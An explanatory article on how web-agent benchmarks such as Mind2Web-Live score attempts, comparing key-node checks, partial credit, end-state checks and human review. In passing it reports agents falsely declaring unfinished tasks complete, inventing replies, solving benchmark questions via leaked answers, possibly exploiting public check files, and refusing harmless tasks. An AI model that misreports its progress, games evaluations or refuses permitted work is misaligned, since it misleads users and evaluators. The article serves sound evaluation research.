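Key nodes also help developers see where an agent goes wrong. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to track a rebate from the hardware chain Menards for a customer named Monty Lue. It reached the "Track Your Rebate" page, then declared the task finished without filling in the form. A success rate would count this only as a failure, while separate checks on the page and the fields would show that the agent found the form but left it empty, a different problem from failing to find the page.

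With enough attempts, developers can look for patterns. Pan and colleagues, for example, plotted GPT-4's accuracy on key nodes at each step of the recorded paths. But a missed node shows only where an attempt departed from the annotator's expectations. Developers still have to read the trajectory to find out whether the agent misunderstood the page, the site blocked it, or it took a valid route the annotator hadn't considered.

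#### Steadier scores

Completion rates are probably steadier than success rates because small accidents affect them less. A task that misses one node out of five loses 20% of its completion score but all of its success score.

Pan and colleagues' repeated runs offer only weak support. Completion varied less than success for three of the six models and more for the other three. The average standard deviation was about 2.2 points for completion and 2.3 for success. The models' scores spanned 13.5 points on completion and 9.7 on success, so completion separated the models somewhat better with about the same noise. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs.

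Changing the test conditions also had mixed effects. When Pan and colleagues switched GPT-3.5 from Chrome to Firefox, success rose by 3.7 points and completion by 1.9. When they moved it from Windows to Linux, success fell by 1.1 points and completion by 3.7.

Partial credit also cannot make up for a small set of tasks. *Bank-World* has only 25 tasks per setting, and each model attempts every task eight times. Sol, the leading model in one setting, had a mean partial score of 0.638, with a 95% interval from 0.484 to 0.784. The interval is wide because a different set of 25 tasks could have produced a quite different score.

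### Easy nodes and equal weights

The completion rate counts every node equally, though some are much harder to reach than others. The first node often checks only that the agent is on the right site, which takes almost no skill because the instruction usually names the site. If testers average over tasks, opening the home page is worth 33% of the score on the Steam task of adding Dota 2 content to a cart, which has three nodes, and 14% on the Yelp mover task, which has seven.

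This inflates scores but often has little effect on comparisons between agents. If every agent reaches the first node, that node adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The inflation matters when someone treats a completion rate as an absolute measure of ability, or compares rates from datasets with different proportions of easy nodes.

Testers can instead give important nodes more points. In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, each task's checkpoints carry points according to their importance. Someone has to decide, for example, whether finding the right colleague is worth one point or two. Different weights can change which agent scores highest, and there is no obvious way to check that the weights are right.

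Existing weights can also be unsuitable. When Ma and colleagues adapted ScienceWorld, an older set of text-based science tasks, they found its subgoals too sparse and too unevenly weighted to reflect how well language models were doing. They wrote new subgoals and weighted them equally, which is crude but makes the assumption behind the score easy to see.

### When part of a task is worth nothing

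A more serious objection is that a user may get no benefit from a partly finished task. Someone who asks for a hotel booking has no room if the agent stops at the payment page, even after reaching nine of ten key nodes.

Gill and colleagues' results show how far partial scores can depart from usefulness. Each KNOWS task has about six checkpoints, which are milestones such as a finished title slide. Each checkpoint contains several evaluation steps, such as whether the title is in bold. Gill and colleagues report a success rate and three partial measures:

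- *Average successful checkpoints* is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
- *Average checkpoint fraction* is the share of correct steps within each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
- *Step fraction* is the share of correct steps in the whole task.

One task is to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds. Its four checkpoints have six, eight, four and four steps. If an agent gets four of these 22 steps wrong, the scores depend on where the errors fall.

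| Measure | One error in each checkpoint | All four errors in the eight-step checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | 0% | 75% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | 80% | 88% |
| Step fraction | 82% | 82% |

The last two measures also differ in whether they average or pool, but within a single task. The checkpoint fraction gives every checkpoint equal weight, while the step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps.

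The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, completed 2.7% of the KNOWS tasks. It scored 35.4% on successful checkpoints, 70.0% on checkpoint fraction and 64.7% on step fraction, so the reported result for the same work could be 3% or 70%, depending on the measure. One of Comet's slide decks scored 54% on checkpoint fraction and 59% on step fraction, but Gill and colleagues judged it "practically unusable" because its layout was so messy. It scored only 14% on successful checkpoints, the strictest partial measure, which in this case came closest to reflecting what the user would have received.

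Partial scores can still help developers decide what to fix, since an agent that reaches the payment page every time needs a different repair from one that never finds the hotel. But a developer who tries only to raise completion may end up with an agent that gets further in more tasks without finishing them. Success can even fall as completion rises, as it did in some of Pan and colleagues' experiments with giving agents feedback.

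### Rules that limit partial credit

Several teams have tried to keep partial credit while reducing the reward for unfinished or worthless work.

Xu and colleagues reserve half of the score for finishing:

partial score = 0.5 × share of points earned + 0.5 × full completion

The partial score is the average of the fraction of points earned and full completion, which is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 90% of the points therefore scores 45%, and earning the last 10% would raise its score by 55 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the available points on average. The rule halves the credit for failed attempts regardless of whether the completed part is useful.

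*WebArena-Pro* (2026) divides each task into requirements, some of which are prerequisites for others. If an agent fails a prerequisite, every requirement that depends on it also counts as failed. The partial score is then the share of requirements that passed.

*Mind2Web 2* goes further by making some requirements critical. If an agent fails a critical requirement, the part of the task containing that requirement scores zero. If it passes them all, the score is the average of its scores on the non-critical requirements. One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, and each piece counts only if it meets all of its own requirements. An agent that finds four suitable pieces and stays within the budget would score 80%, while one that finds all five but overspends would score zero. The agent thus earns partial credit for finding furniture the user could buy, rather than for searching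 in the right places.

*Bank-World* has a similar rule. Failing a mandatory requirement sets the whole score to zero. In its single-turn tasks, both the main decision and the required actions are mandatory.

The Yelp mover task shows how much these rules differ. The table assumes that all seven nodes carry equal points, that the sorting and the three filters depend on searching in the right city, and that every node is critical.

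| Attempt | Share of nodes | Half reserved for finishing | Prerequisites | Critical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Yelp and stops | 14% | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Does everything except sort by rating | 86% | 43% | 86% | 0% |
| Does everything but searches in Boston | 86% | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| Does everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A plain completion rate gives the agent that searched in Boston as much credit as the one that forgot to sort, although a user looking for movers in Honolulu can't use the Boston results. The prerequisite rule scores the two attempts differently. The critical-requirement rule gives no partial credit, only success or failure, because every key node is by definition a step that the task requires and so counts as critical.

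*Mind2Web 2* avoids this outcome because many of its tasks ask for several separate things, and a user who asked for five pieces of furniture can still use four. Most Mind2Web-Live tasks ask for one thing, such as a filtered list or a full cart. An annotator could still decide that some key nodes matter less to the user than others, since a list of Honolulu movers saves the user some work even if it isn't sorted by rating. But people could disagree about that judgement too. A reviewer who checked 15 of *Mind2Web 2*'s sets of requirements accepted all of them but suggested changes to how strictly two awarded partial credit.

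A combined score also does not necessarily show which agent is better. Applying Xu and colleagues' formula to the 2024 WebCanvas results gives Claude 3 Opus 27.4% and Mixtral 27.3%. A reader who saw only these nearly equal scores would not know that one model got further while the other finished more often.

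## What a full score proves: skipped work, undone steps and wrong answers

An agent that reaches every key node of a task counts as successful. But annotators choose key nodes by asking whether the task requires each one, and Pan and colleagues give them no step for checking whether the finished list is enough to complete the task.

A condition is necessary if nobody can complete the task without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees completion. Choosing a date is necessary for booking a train, but not sufficient. Meeting several necessary conditions may not be sufficient either. A traveller who has chosen a date, a route and a seat still has no ticket until she pays.

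If D means that the agent did the task, and N₁ to Nₖ are the task's key nodes, the definition of a key node gives only this:

D → N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₖ

If the annotator was right that a node was unavoidable, an agent that missed it did not do the task. A full score proves success only if reaching every node guarantees that the agent did the task. Otherwise, the checks can produce a false pass, which is an incorrect attempt marked as successful.

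### Answers found without using the site

Unlike a check on the answer, key nodes can show whether an agent visited a required page. One Mind2Web-Live task is to find Qatar Airways' baggage allowance for economy class. An agent could read the figure on the airline's site, in a Google result or on a travel forum, and give the same reply each time. A key node on the airline's page distinguishes the first case from the other two.

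Xue and colleagues tested how many tasks an agent could solve while barely using the sites. Their agent wrote one Google query, clicked on a returned link and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. They ran it on 100 WebVoyager tasks sampled across the benchmark's 15 sites, checked the results by hand and found that it solved 51%.

They then ran the agent on 100 tasks from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and it solved 22%. Its success depended heavily on how many steps a person needed for the task.

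| Difficulty | Steps a person needs | Tasks in the sample | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 5 | 33 | Nearly 50% |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 34 | 18% |
| Hard | 11 or more | 33 | 3% |

This means that about half of WebVoyager's tasks require only a search engine, not that other agents got half their successes that way. Whether that is a problem depends on the test's purpose. A search result is enough for a user who wants the baggage allowance, but a developer learns very little from it about whether the agent can operate an airline's website. For their main tests, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google. An agent can ignore that instruction, whereas a key node shows whether it reached the page.

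Key nodes allow some shortcuts. If a Google link leads straight to the page that a node requires, the agent passes that node, as Pan and colleagues intended. The shortcut fails only when the task also requires an action on the site, such as setting a filter or filling in a form.

#### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may also find a benchmark's questions and answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web and reads pages before answering. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent retrieved a page that contained the answer. It was right 97.53% of the time on one group of these questions, compared with 84.37% when its searches returned only addresses connected with the benchmark.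 This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard, but widely copied questions may be easier. Wang and colleagues estimated that whole scores were inflated by up to 4%.

A model that finds a leaked answer may be able to solve the question without it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, after improved detection flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got five of its 11 flagged questions right on the second try, according to its system card.

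Evaluators can also plant information to find out where a success came from. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares runs in which the agent receives a correct value with runs in which it receives a matching incorrect one. If the score rises only with the correct value, the agent probably relied on it.

Key nodes protect against copied answers because an agent that copies an answer from a forum hasn't set any filters on the site. But Mind2Web-Live is public, and its files contain the addresses and parameter values that the checks require. An agent that found those files could type in the addresses without working out how to use the site.

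### What the final node proves

Pan and colleagues tested sufficiency by reviewing the final key nodes, which were enough to establish completion in 46 of the 104 test tasks (44%).

Checking only the final node often isn't enough. In the Delta trip search, an agent could pass the last check, which is on the URL, after typing the wrong ticket number. Another Mind2Web-Live task is to find out what to do after losing something on a Megabus coach. Opening the right help page is most of that task, so checking for that page alone may well be enough.

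The result is good evidence against checking only the last node, which would risk false passes in 58 of the 104 tasks. It does not show that all the nodes together are sufficient in every task. In the other 46 tasks, the last node alone is enough, so the full list is too. For the 58, the question remains open because Pan and colleagues asked only whether the last node was sufficient.

They also conclude that checking only the final state or outcome is inadequate on sites that testers can't fully reproduce. This goes further than their evidence, because a final state can contain much more than the final node. In the Yelp task of finding a mover in Honolulu, the last node might be the sort order, but the address at that point also contains the service, the city and all three filters. A tester who checked the whole address at the end would cover all seven requirements.

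### "Ever reached" and "true at the end"

Because the checks run after every action, a check can pass at one point and fail later. An "ever reached" rule still counts the earlier pass, while a "true at the end" rule requires the condition to hold when the attempt finishes. Pan and colleagues award a point when the agent reaches a node and describe no way of losing it, which implies "ever reached". AgentBoard's progress rate likewise never falls during an attempt.

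Let cᵢ(t) be 1 if check *i* passes after action *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T* be the last action. A full score then requires:

- **Ever reached:** for every *i*, cᵢ(t) = 1 for at least one *t*
- **True at the end:** for every *i*, cᵢ(T) = 1

The "ever reached" rule is more lenient and can pass an agent that never met all the requirements at once. On Yelp, an agent could tick the filter for moving vehicles, untick it and then tick the one for large appliances. It would collect both nodes without seeing a list of movers that handle both. A tester could prevent this by requiring all the checks to pass after the same action. That rule would still accept an agent that finished the task and then clicked on something else.

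However, the stricter rules work only for conditions that last, such as a filter in the URL. A click is over at once, and a form's fields may disappear once the agent submits it. Five of the seven Delta checks concern clicks and fields, so the "true at the end" rule could fail a perfect attempt. A tester using this rule would have to decide for each node whether the condition should last.

The choice also depends on how attempts end. The prompt for Pan and colleagues' agent lists actions such as clicking, searching and going back, but none for declaring the task finished. In their main experiments, they used a step limit instead. Such an agent may have to keep acting after it has done the task, so it would be unfair to fail it for leaving the right page.

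### Five hard cases

The table shows how the two rules treat five kinds of attempt if the tester checks only key nodes, not the agent's reply.

| Attempt | Ever reached | True at the end | Did the agent do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right filter, then clears it | Pass | Fail | Usually not |
| Opens the right page but reports the wrong fact | Pass | Pass | No |
| Types the address of the filtered results | Pass | Pass | Yes, if the site applied the filters |
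| Adds the right item to the cart twice | Pass | Pass, unless the check covers quantity | No |
| Opens a form but doesn't submit it | Depends on the nodes | Depends on the nodes | No |

An agent might clear a filter because it returned too few results, or lose it by starting a new search. Requiring the filter to be on at the end correctly fails an agent that leaves the user with an unfiltered list, but it also fails one that noted the right businesses, cleared the filter and then reported them.

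Order matters in the same way when an agent changes a selection. Xue and colleagues describe an attempt to find black blazers at Uniqlo in which OpenAI's Operator selected blue by mistake, then corrected it to black. Both rules would pass that attempt. If an agent switched from black to blue instead, the "ever reached" rule would still pass the attempt.

Neither rule catches a filter that the user didn't ask for. An include match on `WiFi.free` passes even if the agent also limited the list to car parks that are open now, which may hide some the user wanted.

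Xue and colleagues give an example of an agent reporting a wrong fact, from a task on the car dealer CarMax. The task was to see Nissans and Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but the agent's reply included a Honda in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and another in Murrieta, California. Key nodes on the makes and the location could show whether the agent had set up the search correctly, but not whether its reply matched the results.

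Xue and colleagues did not give their LLM judge the agent's final reply, partly because agents can invent replies. Their human reviewers also worked from the actions and screenshots. A success in their results therefore means the agent got the site into the right state, much like a full key-node score.

An agent can type an address instead of clicking through the site. If the site responds the same way to both, the user gets the same page and the pass is correct. But the check compares text in the address, not what the page displays. If an agent added `attrs=WiFi.free` to the address of a Yelp page that ignores it, and the text stayed in the address, the check would pass even though no filter was on.

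If an agent clicks "Add to Cart" twice and adds an extra item, it still keeps the pass from the first click. In general, key nodes detect when an agent fails to do something required, but not when it does something it shouldn't. Under the "ever reached" rule, the score can't fall during an attempt, so an agent that tries every option on a page will eventually select the right ones. A step limit makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

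In the Menards rebate task, the agent stopped at the empty form without submitting it. The attempt fails under both rules if the nodes include filling in the fields or submitting the form. It would pass under both if the only nodes were reaching the site and the form's page.

### Stopping too early

The agent in the Menards attempt justified stopping by saying it had guided the user to the right section. Pan and colleagues describe three reasons agents stop too early. An agent may simplify the task in its reasoning, for example from filling in a form to finding it. It may plan an action that fails, and later mistake the plan for something it did. Or it may get stuck and lower its standard for what counts as finished.

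The Human Alignment Score, another measure in their paper, penalizes this mistake fairly lightly. It compares an agent's decision to stop with whether the agent had finished the task. An agent that wrongly declares a task complete scores the share of key nodes it reached, while one still trying at the step limit scores only 0.8 times that share. If each reached six of seven nodes, the first would score 0.86 and the second 0.69.

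Chung, Byun and colleagues, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, measured how often agents find the right item and then fail to finish. They built ten imitation websites that record each meaningful change, such as opening an item or submitting a form. In one example, the agent found the right code repository and typed a title for a new issue but never submitted the issue.

| Agent | Found the right item | Finished the task after finding it |
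|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 43.6% | 55.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 87.7% | 86.2% |

These figures suggest what happens when a list of nodes ends too soon. If the last node on these sites were opening the right item, 44% to 49% of the three smaller agents' passes would be false, compared with about 14% for OpenAI's agent. The rates on live sites could be quite different, but the comparison shows that a missing final node can matter more for weak agents than for strong ones.

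Agents on live sites also stop at the last step. Zhang and colleagues sorted 1,224 attempts at tasks such as purchases and job applications by the furthest stage reached. For six of the eight models, many failures occurred at the final confirmation, where the agent had everything ready but did not send the request, so the user's order or application did not go through. Some of this may be caution, since the researchers also found models refusing harmless tasks that had real consequences.

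### Adding a check on the answer or the end state

The obvious fix is to keep the key nodes and also check what the agent reported or left behind. In the Super Bowl task, the answer checks that Pan and colleagues added in August 2024 would catch an agent that misreads the page, and the key nodes would catch one that finds the score elsewhere.

WebArena-style scoring already combines several checks at the end of an attempt. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena scorer* describes one version, which multiplies the results of checks on the agent's reply, the current URL and the content of chosen pages, so a zero on any check makes the whole score zero. For the content check, the software opens those pages itself and inspects particular elements.

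A tester could do something similar on a live shop by opening the cart in the agent's browser after the attempt. Checking the items and quantities would catch a duplicate, a cleared cart or a click that produced an error. The key nodes would still be useful because an end state may have another cause, such as an earlier attempt that left an item in the cart. In its rules for judging attempts, the AGI Company addresses this by requiring an item that the current run created or changed, and it doesn't accept an empty screen as proof that the agent deleted something.

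When a task requires the agent to submit something, Zhang and colleagues' method of intercepting the final request detects several of the hard cases. An agent that stops early normally sends no request, and one that wrongly orders two of an item sends a different quantity from the one in the human's recorded request.

These additions require money and effort. One extra check per task would add 542 checks to Mind2Web-Live's 2,439, an increase of 22%, and someone would have to maintain each one. Zhang and colleagues note that the cost of live sessions, network monitoring and judging limited how many repeated trials they could run. Each added check could also fail a valid attempt.

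Checks on answers and end states also produce false passes. Xue and colleagues cite results for 1,302 attempts on five benchmarks, most of which use such checks on sites or software that the testers control. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes, so about one in six was false. They agreed with 100% of the passes on WorkArena, a set of tasks in workplace software, 79.0% on WebArena, and only 25% on AssistantBench, which compares answers with stored ones. The reported rates suggest that the AssistantBench figure is based on about four passes.

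The test for the Yelp parking search is harder to fix than one for a purchase, because the search results change and the agent submits nothing. A tester can require the Wi-Fi filter to be on when the agent reads the results and save that page, but then needs a person or a language model to compare the agent's reply with it.

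## Valid routes that miss a key node

Pan and colleagues treat a missed key node as proof that an agent did not complete its task. That is fair only if every valid route passes through the node. If an agent completes the task without it, the check marks a correct attempt as failed.

### Key nodes as landmarks

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, call an unavoidable state a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia define a landmark in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011, first published in 2004) as a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. In their example with toy blocks, block D sits on block C, and C has to end up on block A. Nobody can lift C while D is on it, so "nothing is on C" is a landmark.

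In their notation, a task consists of a set of actions *A*, an initial state *I* and a set of goal facts *G*. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that starts from *I* and makes every fact in *G* true. Then:

*L* is a landmark if, for every plan, *L* is true after the first *i* actions for some *i* from 0 to *n*.

Each check in Mind2Web-Live depends on the assumption that every valid route will satisfy it. For the Yelp parking task, the assumption is that every valid route makes `WiFi.free` appear under `attrs` in the URL. A single valid route without that text would disprove this, but no number of routes with it would prove it. The annotator usually works from one recorded path. If the person finished without a fact, that fact is not a landmark, but a fact that does appear on the path may still be missing from other valid routes.

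The claim also applies to the exact text of the check, which is narrower than the requirement it tests. Finding a mover in Honolulu requires looking for movers somehow, but many people could do that without setting `find_desc` to `Movers`.

Whether a fact is a landmark also depends on the goal. If the goal of the parking task is a browser showing a list filtered for free Wi-Fi, the filter is part of the goal and therefore a landmark, because every plan ends with the goal facts true. But if the goal is for the user to learn of a suitable car park, the filter is only one way to achieve it. The instruction doesn't mention a filter, so the second reading is at least as natural. Many disagreements about whether an attempt was valid are about how to define the goal.

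#### How hard landmarks are to verify

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists generally expect that no method solves all such problems quickly. To confirm a landmark, a program has to rule out every plan that avoids it, which is as hard as deciding whether a task has any plan at all. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) notes that most programs that extract landmarks therefore find only some of them.

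The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular website task is hard to analyse. A more basic problem for annotators is that, unlike a planning program, they don't start with a complete list of the available actions. Nobody has such a list for a live website, its search box and every search engine that links to it.

Annotators can still borrow a technique from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose program starts from a known landmark and looks for facts that every way of reaching it requires. They can work backwards from the goal and check at each step whether the site offers another way. For example, a ticket number is a safe key node if a form won't submit without it. A menu button that leads to the form is less safe, because the page may have other links to the form.

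Sometimes an agent has to reach at least one of several states, but no particular one is required. *The LAMA Planner* (2014), which describes a planning program, calls a set of facts a disjunctive landmark if at least one of them has to be true at some point. On Yelp, an agent might have to either apply the Wi-Fi filter or open a listing that mentions free Wi-Fi. Neither is a landmark alone, but the pair might be a disjunctive landmark.

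### Four routes around a check

The routes below are hypothetical, but each would give the user what the instruction asks for. Each uses a check from the dataset, except that the Super Bowl checks are described generically.

| Valid route | Check that it misses | Rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Searches Yelp for limousine parking and opens listings until one mentions free Wi-Fi | `WiFi.free` under `attrs` | URL, include |
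| Follows a search-engine link straight to the menu of an AMC dine-in cinema | A click on "View Full Menu" | Element value, exact |
| Reads the 2020 Super Bowl score in a news story on the NFL's site | The scores section, year and round | URL, exact or include |
| Moves to Steam's add-to-cart link with the Tab key and presses Enter | A path ending in `/a/span` | Element path, exact |

An agent could also type "free Wi-Fi" into Yelp's search box. This route would be valid only if Yelp's search took those words into account, and a tester could find that out only by reading the results. The agent that opens the listings still fails, even though seeing the amenities listed there gives it better evidence than the filter does.

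The cinema example shows that key nodes don't allow every shortcut, because a search-engine link skips any button the annotator clicked on the way. A check on the URL of the menu's page would accept both routes.

It can be hard to judge whether another page contains the same information. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to check the rating and user reviews of the game *Deathloop* on IGN, a games site. It followed a Google result to IGN's review article instead of the page for ratings and user reviews, which they count as a mistake. The article might have been enough for someone who wanted only IGN's own rating, but the instruction also asks for user reviews, so requiring the other page seems reasonable here.

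In the keyboard example, the browser reports a mouse click and a key press on different elements. A click registers on the innermost element under the pointer, which in Steam's case is the text inside the link. Pressing Enter registers on the link itself because it has keyboard focus. The path would then end in `/a`, one level short of the stored answer, and the exact match could fail unless the software treated the two elements as the same. The agent in Pan and colleagues' experiments had no action for pressing a key, so the problem could arise only with other agents.

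Semantic matching would not solve most of these cases, because the agent never used the field or filter that the check inspects.

### How small gaps add up

Because success requires every check to pass, rare exceptions accumulate. Suppose each node has a 3% chance of wrongly failing a valid attempt, independently of the others. A valid attempt at a task with *k* nodes then fails with probability

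1 − 0.97ᵏ

For the dataset's average of 4.5 nodes, that is about 13%. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of nodes and the chance per node.

| Chance per node | 2 nodes | 4.5 nodes | 7 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| 3% | 6% | 13% | 19% | 46% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 30% | 64% |

The 3% is an assumption. Treating exceptions as independent also gives a failure rate close to the worst case, in which exceptions never coincide and 13.5% of valid attempts fail (4.5 × 3%). If exceptions always coincided, only 3% would fail. Some will coincide, because a link that skips one button often skips the next one too.

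Missed nodes affect partial credit much less than the success rate. A valid attempt would still pass 97% of its nodes on average, so the completion rate would hardly change. But an agent that really finished 30% of its tasks would have a measured success rate of about 26%, ignoring false passes.

The error also grows with task length, so an agent equally good at short and long tasks would seem worse at long ones. Most of the drop Pan and colleagues found on more complex tasks is probably real, but false failures could explain part of it.

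### The comparison with step matching

Scoring by key nodes is justified if it is fairer than the alternatives, even if some valid routes miss a node. Step matching fails any agent that departs from the recorded route at all, while key nodes allow a different order, extra pages and most shortcuts.

To compare the two methods, Pan and colleagues ran three models on 40 of their test tasks, once on Mind2Web's saved pages and once on the live sites. Deng and colleagues had trained one of the models, MindAct, on Mind2Web's recordings. The other two were general-purpose models without that training.

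| Model | Saved pages: correct steps | Saved pages: tasks completed | Live sites: key nodes reached | Live sites: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 4 of 40 | 25.5% | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 2 of 40 | 41.1% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 1 of 40 | 35.4% | 4 of 40 |

MindAct outperformed GPT-4 on saved pages but did worse than it on live sites. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that success on saved pages doesn't carry over to the live web. They add that step matching can penalise valid alternatives.

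The comparison can't show how much of the reversal came from the scoring, because other things changed too. The live test took place about a year after MindAct's training, on sites that had since changed. The live agents also had to deal with the effects of their own mistakes, while an agent on saved pages receives the correct history at every step. MindAct had learned to imitate the kind of recording that step matching uses as its answer key, which gave it an advantage on saved pages that has little to do with finishing tasks. The reversal in completed tasks was also only from a lead of two to a deficit of one.

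#### Scoring the same attempts in different ways

A cleaner test would score the same live attempts by both methods and compare the verdicts with human ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for phone apps in *LlamaTouch*. They collected 496 Android tasks, 102 from an older dataset and 394 new ones, and marked the "essential states" for each. These are much like key nodes. One example is a text box on the shopping-cart page with the words "Your cart is empty". Four agents attempted the tasks on an Android emulator or a real phone, and people judged the results.

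People accepted 121 of almost 2,000 attempts. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Scoring method | Valid attempts recognised |
|---|---|
| Same actions as the recording | 0 of 121 |
| All recorded actions in order, with extra ones allowed | 1 of 121 |
| Essential states | 96 of 121 |

This is strong evidence that required states are fairer than required actions. Even so, 25 valid attempts, about one in five, failed the state checks. Tasks in *LlamaTouch* have 2.8 essential states on average. If the failures were independent and the completed tasks were typical, about 8% of valid attempts would have failed each check, well above the 3% assumed earlier. This estimate is rough, because states on the same screen probably fail together and some failures may have causes other than an unexpected route.

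The method also passed about 75 attempts that people rejected, probably in part because 441 of the 496 tasks check only a single screen. As a result, its average completion rate was higher than the rate from human judgments, at 8.67% compared with 6.14%, even though it missed a fifth of the real successes. The modest difference between the two rates hides much larger errors in both directions.

The headline accuracy of 95% also makes these cases hard to see, because agents failed so many tasks that rejecting every attempt would have been 94% accurate.

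### What happens when experts check the rules

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected the 1,302 attempts that Xue and colleagues use for their false-pass figures. Six experts judged the attempts using screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning. The benchmarks' own coded rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts accepted, so 44% of valid attempts were false failures.

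The table shows the success rates on WebArena, the set of copied sites.

| Model | Experts | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules cut Claude's score by almost half but Qwen's by only about a tenth. The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen, but under the rules Qwen came out ahead. That lead is only about three tasks, judging from the percentages, which fit about 78 tasks per model. Even so, false failures don't affect all agents equally, so a tester can't correct for them by adding the same amount to every score.

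Human verdicts are not exact either. When a second expert reviewed GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Some cases may be borderline, but too few to explain Claude's 24-point gap.

WebArena's rules check answers and final states, so an unusual route should not affect the score. In one false failure, the agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that the park was Acadia, but the rule required exactly "Acadia National Park". Mind2Web-Live's exact matches on element values can fail for the same reason. But most of its checks concern where the agent went rather than how it phrased an answer, so the 44% can't be applied to Mind2Web-Live.

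Neither study covers Mind2Web-Live, and no published study seems to have measured how often its checks fail valid attempts. Pan and colleagues compared agents' routes with the recorded ones on 50 tasks, but chose only attempts that had passed every key node. Their comparison shows that different routes can pass, but it can't reveal valid routes that fail because it excluded all failed attempts. Measuring this directly would require people to review failed attempts and count the ones that did what the user asked.

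Testers could also ask people who haven't seen the checks to attempt the tasks. *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 120 tasks on a phone and a desktop computer, reports a human success rate of 75% and a completion rate of 85.1%. The failures could include both people's own mistakes and valid routes the checks didn't anticipate. Reviewing the failed quarter by hand would separate the two and show how high an agent could realistically score.

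### Step limits and discarded tasks

A valid route can also fail by being too long. On an average task, Pan and colleagues' limit of 1.5 times the recorded length leaves an agent about four spare actions. Opening two wrong pages and going back each time would use all four. The Yelp agent that reads one listing after another might run out of actions before it finds one with free Wi-Fi, even if its approach would pass the check.

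The limit keeps tests affordable, but it means that an agent can succeed only by working at roughly the annotator's pace. Xu, Chen and colleagues used a flat limit of 15 turns, and 56% of the attempts by their best agent, based on GPT-4o, ended there. The agent was probably stuck in some of those attempts and just slow in others. Testers could find out by letting a sample continue. Pan and colleagues did not use their limit when a second module judged whether the agent had finished, so scores from those runs reflect a different stopping rule.

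Some of the hardest cases for key nodes were left out of the dataset. Pan and colleagues dropped 142 of the 684 tasks that still worked on the live sites (21%) because their instructions were ambiguous or their key nodes were unclear. Key nodes are hard to define when a task has many equally good routes.

This was sensible for building a benchmark, since a bad check is worse than a missing task. But it means a low rate of false failures on Mind2Web-Live would not show that the method works equally well on whatever a user might ask. For example, if the checks wrongly failed 10% of valid attempts on the 542 remaining tasks and would have wrongly failed 50% on the 142 others, the rate over all 684 would be 18%.

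Pan and colleagues acknowledge that, even on the tasks they kept, annotators may miss some possible paths, and the checks can then penalise correct attempts. They suggest that a language model could judge some of these cases, though the results would be less stable.

### Accepting alternatives

The most direct fix is to use a disjunctive landmark as a check. *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for building tests on Android phones, lets testers combine signals with "and", "or" and ordering rules. For example, a user can turn on airplane mode from the quick-settings panel or the settings app. The two routes end on different screens, so the check accepts evidence from either.

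On Mind2Web-Live, a list of three nodes currently means N₁ and N₂ and N₃. With an alternative for the second, it would become:

N₁ and (N₂ or N₂′) and N₃

This works if the choice at one node doesn't affect the others. Otherwise, an agent could pass by combining parts of two routes. Suppose a task asks for a mover that takes both vehicles and large appliances. An agent could either apply both filters or open one company's page and read that it takes both. If each requirement had a separate node that accepted either the filter or the page, an agent could filter for vehicles, then open the page of a company that takes only appliances. It would pass both nodes without finding a suitable mover.

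Writing a separate list for each route avoids this:

(both filters applied) or (one company's page that mentions both services)

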